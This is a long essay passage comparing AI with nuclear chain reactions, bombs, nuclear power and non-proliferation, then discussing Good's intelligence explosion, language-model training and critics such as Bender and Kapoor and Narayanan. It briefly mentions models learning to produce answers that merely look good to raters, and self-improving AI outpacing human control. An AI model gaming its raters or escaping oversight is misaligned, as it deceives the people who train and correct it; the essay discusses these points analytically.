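*fissions after n rounds = fissions at the start × kⁿ*

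In a chain reaction, k is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next round. If a reaction starts with a million fissions and k is 0.9, about 27 fissions occur in the round a hundred rounds later. If k is 1.1, nearly 14 billion do. In a bomb, k is close to 2 and a round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so eighty rounds can split nearly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

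Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. As the pile grew, a bystander would have seen no change, but Fermi's counters detected longer and longer chains of fissions. When k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below 1, a chain contains about 1/(1 − k) fissions in all, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi used the counts to predict the layer at which k would reach 1. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, an assistant drew out the last control rod. This raised k to about 1.0006, and the reaction rate began doubling about every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor reach half a watt and then shut it down.

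Two minutes is surprisingly long, because a round in that pile took only about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron had come out at once, the reaction would have doubled roughly every second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments that decay seconds, sometimes as much as a minute, later. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so operators have time to move the rods. Above that limit, which the Chernobyl reactor exceeded in 1986, the reaction grows on the immediate neutrons alone, too fast for anyone to react.

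*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) describes how writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, apply the idea of a critical threshold to machines. In their account, adding intelligence to a system might do little until the system can improve itself, after which improvements would come faster than people could follow. The analogy makes the idea easy to picture, but it isn't evidence that AI research has a k above 1. If it does, there is still some hope that slow steps such as building chip factories might keep the growth controllable, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. Fermi could predict when his reactor would reach the threshold, but nobody has measured an equivalent of k for AI research well enough to say how close it is to 1.

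### The jump in explosive power

The atomic bomb was also a jump in the history of explosives, separate from the jump inside a single bomb. Grace notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. In another post, Grace (2015) counts fewer than two doublings in power over the previous 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once.

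Grace belongs to AI Impacts, a group that studies history for evidence about how AI might develop. To measure the jump, the group's *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes that explosives had been improving at a steady percentage rate and calculates that they would have taken about 7,000 years to match the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Other reasonable assumptions still give more than 3,000 years.

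This jump came from the strength of the forces inside the nucleus, not from the chain reaction, which older explosives also used. Their chain reactions were chemical and rearranged the bonds between atoms. Nuclear forces are far stronger than those bonds, so splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released only 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT because it weighed over four and a half tonnes and little more than a kilogram of it underwent fission. Nature has no energy source between the chemical and the nuclear that could have filled the gap. Grace adds that even if bombs had grown steadily stronger between 1938 and 1945, the progress in each of those years would have equaled roughly a thousand years of progress at the ordinary rate.

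She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to this gap, and that seems right for the systems built so far, which span many sizes and levels of ability. An undiscovered method might be vastly better than anything now in use, but the history of the bomb is no reason to expect one, because the bomb's suddenness came from the physics of atoms.

The first nuclear weapons don't seem to have been cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost a bit over $10,000 per ton in 1920. An additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The data are poor, and the comparison makes TNT look cheaper than it should because it leaves out the casing and fuse of an ordinary bomb.

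On the other hand, cost per ton of explosive power leaves out the aircraft needed to deliver it. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the type of bomber that dropped it could carry about 9 tons, so one flight replaced more than 1,600. That was a large jump for an air force, whatever happened to the cost per ton. AI progress could be similarly uneven. A model might improve sharply on a mathematics test while the cost of getting a contract checked barely changed, or the other way round.

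AI Impacts then collected other sudden advances to judge whether AI performance is likely to jump, as its *AI Timelines* explains. By 2020 the group had found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. Large jumps therefore don't require anything as strange as nuclear physics. A bridge can break a record because somebody decided to fund it. But the list doesn't show how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

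### Why nuclear power did not transform industry

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity rose from under 2% in 1970 to a peak of about 17% in the mid-1990s, then fell to about 9% by 2024. Reactors generated somewhat more in 2024 than in the 1990s, but the world's total electricity supply had more than doubled.

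Nuclear fuel's advantage in energy per kilogram saved little money, because fuel is a small part of what nuclear electricity costs. A nuclear plant needs a few truckloads of fuel a year, while a coal plant needs trainloads. But most of the money goes on building the nuclear plant, which uses its heat to boil water and turn a turbine much like the one in a coal plant. Construction also became more expensive as the industry gained experience. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost several times as much per unit of capacity, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. Safety rules changed during construction, projects ran late and interest accumulated. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

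Nuclear power also gave its customers nothing new to invent with. A factory owner who switched from coal-fired to nuclear electricity got the same electricity and had no reason to rearrange the machines. Nuclear power therefore mostly lacked what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarity. Engineers did look for uses outside power stations. Reactors suited submarines, which could stay under water for months because their engines no longer needed air, and they also powered a few icebreakers. The United States spent about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, but the shielding needed to protect the crew was too heavy, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

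AI has done better on both counts, since its users keep finding new things to do with it and it gets cheaper with experience. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts AI, which is useful across the economy and easy to copy, with an atomic technology whose most important geopolitical use was the bomb. Nuclear power is therefore a poor model for how widely AI will spread. It is more useful as a warning about forecasts, because Strauss's contemporaries understood the physics very well and were still badly wrong about the price. A serious accident could also turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl turned many Europeans against reactors, but software that a billion people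 have on their phones would be much harder to shut down.

### What a government can count

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that governments later agreed on limits to testing and on a non-proliferation regime. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now.

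The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works as well as it does largely because inspectors with the right instruments can measure how enriched uranium is, and so tell reactor fuel from weapons material. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched material as enough for a bomb.

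AI has several ingredients, and they differ a lot in how easily a government could control them.

| Ingredient | How people make it | Can they copy it? | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Large enrichment plants | No | Often, from the plants and the traces they leave |
| AI chips | A handful of specialised firms | No | In large data centres, from sales records and power use |
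| Model weights | Training on many chips | Yes, like any file | Hardly |
| Training methods | Research | Yes, by explaining them | Hardly |

Model weights are the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and developers of open-weight models publish them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that safeguards modelled on nuclear verification no longer suffice, because a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction can run a capable model on its own machines, where nobody can monitor the group's requests or enforce restrictions.

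AI also has no equivalent of the line between uranium enriched to about 5% for reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons. The same skill that lets a model find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix also lets it find them for a thief. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, lists AI's beneficial uses among the reasons it is hard to regulate, along with the difficulty of verification and the self-interest of states. A country that gives up a uranium enrichment plant loses fairly little because it can buy reactor fuel abroad, but it might lose much of its next generation of industry if it gave up advanced AI.

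### The case for nuclear-style limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments should control AI through computing power, the row of the table that most resembles uranium. He wants to prevent AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater intelligence than people have, because he doubts anyone could control it. At present, developers need an enormous amount of computing to make such a system. One company makes the machines that etch advanced chips, another manufactures most of the chips, and a few more design them. Aguirre proposes hard legal caps on the computing used to train a model and on the speed at which it can run. Governments could check compliance through those few companies without inspecting everybody's computers.

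Aguirre even thinks that chips are easier to control than uranium, because a chip can help enforce the rules. A regulator could allow a chip to run only for a licensed period or connect only with approved chips. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Phones already use similar hardware to lock when their owners report them stolen.

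Aguirre admits that the scheme would weaken with time. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 2.5 every year, a cap would have to come down almost a hundredfold in five years to keep blocking the same system, and by then it would also apply to much smaller machines. No amount of research will reduce the uranium needed for a bomb by a factor of a hundred. The cap also has to work before anyone trains the forbidden model, because afterwards the weights are a file that can be copied. These limits are a strong argument for acting early, if one agrees with Aguirre about the danger, and for not relying on caps alone.

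Some strategists extend the comparison to deterrence. Under a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving the rival dominance, and every state would hold back because it expected this. Supporters also want governments to track advanced chips as they track fissile material, to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. But nuclear deterrence depends on everyone being able to recognise an attack. It is much harder to tell when a training run has become threatening enough to justify sabotage, and a state that guessed wrong could start the conflict it wanted to avoid.

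António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has invoked both nuclear war and nuclear energy when discussing AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him in 2023 relaying experts' warnings of a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war", and objects that he made divided experts sound unanimous. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls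 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This comparison with the licensing of power stations is much easier to defend than one with bombs. Licensing requires companies to show that their products are safe, which governments can demand without counting every chip.

### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is mostly the wrong goal. Nuclear non-proliferation, they say, took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of general use, a government would have to restrict open-weight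 models and then perhaps access to commercial ones, and repeat the process for the next powerful digital technology.

Their alternative is resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing fixes, and governments did not ration computers. Free automated tools have for years let defenders find flaws on a scale no person could match, and these tools have helped defenders more than attackers. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

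Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They think export controls on chips are a modest measure and that testing before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended, and that the US government is not good at the patient coordination resilience needs. This is awkward for their argument, because a government that cannot organise resilience may find it easier to regulate a few large AI companies than thousands of hospitals. But they are right that a policy with no second line of defence would fail badly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

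The disagreement is partly about how much a delay helps. Restrictions that cause a delay of only a few months achieve very little if nobody uses the time, but those months can matter a great deal when people already know what repair to make.

### Secrecy in 1940 and in 2026

Physicists faced a similar choice before any government did. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission in case Germany built a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris still published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By the summer of 1940, with France defeated, American physicists had set up a committee to review such papers for journals, and it held many back. Fermi and Szilard also withheld their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure, and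 relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since cost also counted against graphite.

Secrecy about fission research may have delayed one rival, but it also alerted the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949.

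In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects communications for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work left to a small team in close contact with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Officials feared that China might steal the work. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA had pushed back on these accounts, which rely on anonymous sources.

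In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The statement does not mention a pause. In it, the companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

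In both episodes, researchers withheld a discovery because an enemy might use it, but the secret matters more in 2026. A German physicist who read Fermi's graphite results would still have needed tonnes of graphite and uranium, whereas someone who learns a mathematical attack needs only a computer, though perhaps a very large one. VandeHei writes that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing. If they are right, the need for chips would give some of the protection that the need for uranium gave in 1940.

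The secret is probably also harder to keep. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and VandeHei reports that Google had made progress too. This suggests that any laboratory with a good enough model could do the same. Everyone else can now infer from the public warning that there is something to find, much as Flyorov did from the empty journals. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure but not slower research, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of fission supports her argument.

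Cryptographers have a remedy that the physicists of 1940 lacked. Newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This is resilience in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, but it depends on the secret being kept until others have switched too, and a small hospital will not change its encryption as quickly as an AI company. Even a complete change can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

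## Why cognition may be a special thing to imitate

People who think AI differs in kind from earlier technologies are usually thinking of something like its ability to do research. Uranium was only something for physicists to study, whereas AI models did part of the cryptography research of 2026 themselves. It isn't enough for these people to say that AI takes over some of an organ's work, because cooking did that for the gut. They have to explain what is special about the brain's work, and they usually answer that every other technology depends on it.

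### Good's "last invention"

The statistician I. J. Good gave this answer its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design one better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. This argument is a conjecture, because each better machine might be much harder to design than the one before, although Gizmodo calls it a simple and elegant proof.

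Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave this out. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence just before the condition. The same collection includes his forecast that someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century.

Turing had already warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that they would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could switch it off (recalled in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good gave a reason to expect larger consequences, since the machine he described would go on to invent things. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more than another tool because it would speed up progress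 in every other field, and that the history of other breakthroughs was a poor guide to its arrival.

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Every technology and institution depends on thought. People invented the steam engine, decided where to put it and wrote the safety laws for it.
2. Earlier machines replaced muscle or a particular mental operation, such as addition, and left general thought to people.
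3. A machine that imitated general thought well enough could therefore work in any activity that involves thinking, including the invention and management of other technologies.
4. So that machine would not be one more item in the series that runs from the steam engine to the internet. It could take over what people contributed to all the others.

More recent writers have supplied intermediate steps in the argument. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, contrast engines, which amplified muscle, with AI, which amplifies thought. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, emphasizes generality. A car may transform transport, but it has no obvious effect on how baristas make coffee. On this view, whether AI is a normal technology depends on whether it will keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people can.

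That seems mostly right about step 3. If AGI is a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, then it can do the thinking in nearly any activity, more or less by definition. The argument needs evidence that imitation can produce such a system and that the other steps are true.

### How a machine learns to imitate thought

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never finished, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this as an early warning against hype. Lovelace's description fitted nearly all software for more than a century, because somebody had to know how to do a task before a machine could do it.

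Good expected his machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, which was a good guess. He also thought its designers would first need to understand the brain or human thought better, but he seems to have been wrong about that, since developers made a lot of progress by training networks on what people had written.

A language model starts with random weights. Its developers give it text and have it guess each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be only a piece of a word). They score every guess:

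*error = −log (probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)*

The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Some words are hard to guess without thought, although thought is not an explicit part of this procedure. Bender discusses a pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, the police refuse protestors a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it. Someone translating them into French has to know who "they" are, since the pronoun must match in gender. Word patterns often give the right answer, but in general the choice takes some knowledge of the world. Training to predict text strengthens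 whatever in the network helps it choose correctly, whether that is a shallow pattern or something closer to knowledge, and it is difficult to tell which from its output.

Imitation also pulls a model towards what is typical in its training data. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues point out that these models are most accurate in situations that are common in that data and least accurate in rare or new ones. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi add that a model's output may give no sign that a situation is unlike those it was trained on.

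A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers and train the model to predict those. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices:

*probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

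When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. When one answer leads by two points, raters prefer it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. This is still imitation in a broad sense, because the model gets better only at what raters can recognise as good. It can also learn to produce answers that merely look good.

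In the next stage, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes, say, 64 attempts at a problem. If two succeed, training makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the failures less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, or even know one, as long as a computer can check the model's attempts.

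This is how a machine can go beyond what people have shown it. The clearest early case was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In its 2016 match with Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, it made a winning move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. A successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it could learn to play chess better than any person from little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. Language models trained on checkable problems have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not.

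Lovelace's description no longer holds in mathematics and programming, where a machine can find a method that nobody knew how to program. But the training technique needs a reliable way to check results, and the model must succeed at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. No program can check during training whether a contract will survive a lawsuit ten years later. For work like that, models still depend mostly on human examples and ratings.

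### Why imitation is useful

A machine could in principle think well and still be very hard to use. One that imitates people avoids much of this difficulty. Anyone who can write a request to a colleague can write one to a language model, whereas using earlier computers required learning a programming language or the menus of a particular product.

Office work already includes reading documents and answering messages, so an AI system that can do these tasks can be useful before anyone reorganises the office. This helps to explain why so many people started using AI without waiting for their employers.

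Imitation also gives developers a general way to add skills. As theahura puts it, they can pay enough people to record themselves doing a task, then include the recordings in the next round of training. This takes a lot of human labour, and a good part of what looks like the machine's ability comes from that labour. Bender cites an estimate that collecting and labelling data takes about 80% of the effort of building a machine-learning product, and notes that the work is often badly paid.

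The most important advantage may be that artificial minds can be copied. Bostrom noted in 2003 that once somebody has built one, another costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it. Printers can copy a surgical textbook a million times, but each copy is useful in an operating theatre only if its reader has years of training. If a model has learned to apply the textbook's contents, a copy of the model can apply them too.

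Critics have raised several objections to the argument. All of them limit what follows from it, but none defeats it as a claim about a machine that can do nearly all cognitive work. The argument does fail when applied to a system that merely talks well.

### Earlier technologies of thought

People had been mechanising thought long before electronic computers. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables like factory work. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a slightly larger group turned these into columns of simple instructions, and several dozen people, known as computers, only added and subtracted. Babbage saw that a machine could do the adding, and designed one. Human computers went on working in observatories, armies and aircraft research until electronic machines, also called computers, replaced them.

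This history supports the claim that earlier machines left general thought to people. The machine took over addition only after de Prony had separated it from the work that required understanding, and people still chose the formulas.

Markets and bureaucracies are harder cases. Neither has a mind, but both have run large parts of human life for centuries. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why it became scarce. The price change replaces some of the thinking that a planner would otherwise have to do. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, calling bureaucracies and markets "vast distributed computers".

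Farrell and colleagues, who include the psychologist Alison Gopnik, place language models in this family. A price compresses many facts about production into one number and loses most of them. A language model also compresses a huge body of writing with losses, and lets people do new things with the result. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues think AI may matter as much as print or markets did. They reject the comparison with electricity nearly as firmly as they reject talk of superintelligence, because technologies that handle information have affected societies differently from technologies that supply power.

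If they are right, AI falls outside the series of engines only because it belongs to an older series that includes print. Print also brought misinformation and fights over who profited from other people's writing, and societies responded with editors, libel law and peer review. That history is probably more useful to a government worried about chatbots than the history of the electric motor.

But every earlier technology of this kind needed people to do the thinking. In a market, a manufacturer has to work out what to use instead of tin, and in a bureaucracy, a clerk has to decide which rule fits the case. Farrell and colleagues themselves write that these technologies would have had "no purchase" without the human ability to form new beliefs and goals. Bostrom had made a related point about companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely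 connected to count as single intellects.

Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI also needs thinking people inside it, and that making models larger wouldn't change this, because the models only generate text and have no conception of truth. That describes training on human text fairly well, but it fits training on checkable results less well, because success there depends on whether an answer is correct, regardless of how closely it resembles human writing. A model trained this way can get better at algebra by trying problems, which a library catalogue cannot do. Farrell and colleagues also grant that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from forming and revising its own picture of the world.

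*Closer to Language than Steam* contains the same uncertainty in mathematical form. Fang and colleagues write the output of mental work as

*output = A × capacity^α × knowledge^β × effort^γ*

where *A* stands for the efficiency of institutions and the exponents, which add up to one, show how much each factor matters. Writing and print increased the knowledge that people could use. AI multiplies their capacity and their effort as well. Suppose all three exponents are one third. Doubling knowledge then raises output by 26%, while doubling both capacity and effort raises it by 59%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is an illustration.

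In the first formula, output falls to zero if human effort does, however good the AI is. That is right for writing, since a library without readers produces nothing. In Fang and colleagues' second formula, either a person or an AI does each task and total output is the sum, so output continues even when no person does anything. They treat both formulas as descriptions of one revolution, but only the first resembles the history of writing.

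According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik has recalled that Socrates disliked writing because people would believe whatever they read and could not question it. Unlike a book, a chatbot can respond to a reader's questions, which in Socrates' time took another person, though its answers may be false.

AI may be the first technology that can supply general thought, whereas earlier technologies of thought stored or organised it.

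### Whether power comes from intelligence or from tools

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that thought should be central to the argument. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they can change the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and technology. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they think AI should be compared with people who use AI.

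Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to beat trained people by a wide margin in only a few kinds of mental work. Chess is one, because fast calculation decides the game and a human partner can add almost nothing to the program's moves. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

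Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, accepts that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it in the 1980s. Tetlock found a small number of people who did much better than the rest, and later researchers made group forecasts more accurate by weighting the members' predictions. Somebody writing in 1980 might have thought that nobody could forecast better than professional pundits. Alexander adds that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for making the best possible election forecasts.

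In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point, since they never said that biology fixes human ability. Better data and tools improve human forecasts, and AI is one of those tools, so progress in AI can help both sides of the comparison. This is fair, but it makes the comparison much less informative. If people may use the best AI available, AI alone can outperform them only when they add nothing or get in the way. That has happened in chess, and the disagreement is over how many other activities it will happen in. Their prediction is a better test in its original form, which gives the human forecasters only simple automated tools.

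The history of human power can support either side. Brains like ours existed for a few hundred thousand years before anyone built a city, so intelligence alone isn't enough. But those brains eventually produced the tools behind human power, and no other animal did so with the same raw materials. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence is an advantage, since horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without it. Survival is the wrong measure here, because it leaves out the power to alter the climate or build reactors, which horseshoe crabs lack. Klotz accepts that general intelligence gives people extraordinary power in the short term and calls it a "meta-capability" that helps its owner acquire other capabilities, which is very close to saying that every technology depends on thought.

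An AI also starts from a better position than early humans did, because it begins with much of what people have written down and can use their software. It lacks money, legal authority, laboratories and hands, and people decide whether to provide these. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a smaller effect, since thought is only one of several necessary inputs. If a thousand excellent drug designers shared one laboratory, for example, access to the laboratory would soon limit their progress.

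### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, particularly across species. Klotz goes further and treats "intelligent" as a judgement about how a system handles particular situations, rather than as a name for something inside it. If Klotz is right, there may be no general ability for a machine to imitate, only many separate ones.

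Alexander's favourite answer is a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either. There is no obvious way to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but everybody agrees that a jumbo jet is larger.

The parody shows that a vague scale can still have clear extremes, but it is less helpful for judging the AI systems that exist. A jumbo jet is larger than a person by every ordinary measure, including length, weight and volume. The AI of 2026 is more like the snake, because it does better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mental work and worse than an ordinary employee at others.

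The argument only needs a machine that can do many kinds of mental work, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. Bender thinks even this breadth is partly an illusion, because the name "AI" makes separate systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating text sound like one flexible learner. She is right about those systems, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and discuss a medical treatment plan, all with the same weights, so the breadth is real for work that people do in text.

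How a model gets that breadth matters a great deal. If abilities transfer, practice at mathematics might make a model better at planning a shipping schedule, and it could do work that nobody had recorded. If they mostly don't, developers have to follow theahura's recipe one activity at a time and pay for new recordings and checks in each. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that no single breakthrough will let machines learn quickly in every setting. They note that language models can already learn tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but only a limited set of them.

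Even without much transfer between trades, AI could end up just as broad, but it would spread through separate projects in each trade, with people there doing part of the inventing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the steam engine as spreading this way. The objection therefore weakens only the case for a sudden arrival.

### ELIZA and the imagined mind

In 1950 Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which. The woman tries to help, while the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often if a computer took the man's place. As Bender says, a machine's ability to hold an open conversation would have seemed very good evidence of thought at the time.

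In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, undermined that evidence with ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to ask what made the user think so. If a user typed "everybody", it could ask whom in particular the user had in mind. Weizenbaum had the program play the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions, so it needed almost no knowledge of the world.

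Joseph Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules of his program ELIZA would realise that it understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists were excited about using it to bring therapy to more people. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a computer with understanding because it produces fluent language.

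Bender explains the effect by how people read. Readers interpret the words by asking what somebody with the writer's knowledge and beliefs must have been trying to convey, so they have to imagine a mind behind the text. They do this by reflex, even when they know that a machine produced it. Bender thinks today's chatbots affect people in the same way, because they too only manipulate the form of language, although using much more complicated methods.

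Fenoglio (2026) makes a philosophical version of the objection in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that when a person and a language model exchange messages, only the person can hold anyone to a standard of correctness or take responsibility for what follows. In Fenoglio's view, a more capable model would not change this, because the difference lies in the person's position within human practices, and no performance test could show that a machine held that position.

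Both may be right about minds, but that would do little damage to the argument. A steam engine has no muscles, but it replaced muscle because mill owners were paying for a turning shaft. Likewise, someone who needs a working program or a valid proof can use one even if the machine that wrote it understood nothing. If Fenoglio's claim holds at every level of capability, it gives no basis for predicting how capable machines will become or how much work they will do.

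Users of Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA were convinced that it understood them when it did not, so the feeling that a chatbot understands is almost no evidence that it can do a person's job. Results that somebody can check independently are much better evidence, and on these today's models far surpass ELIZA, which could not have written a working program. In fields without good checks, such as therapy or political advice, people still rely largely on the impression that misled Weizenbaum's users.

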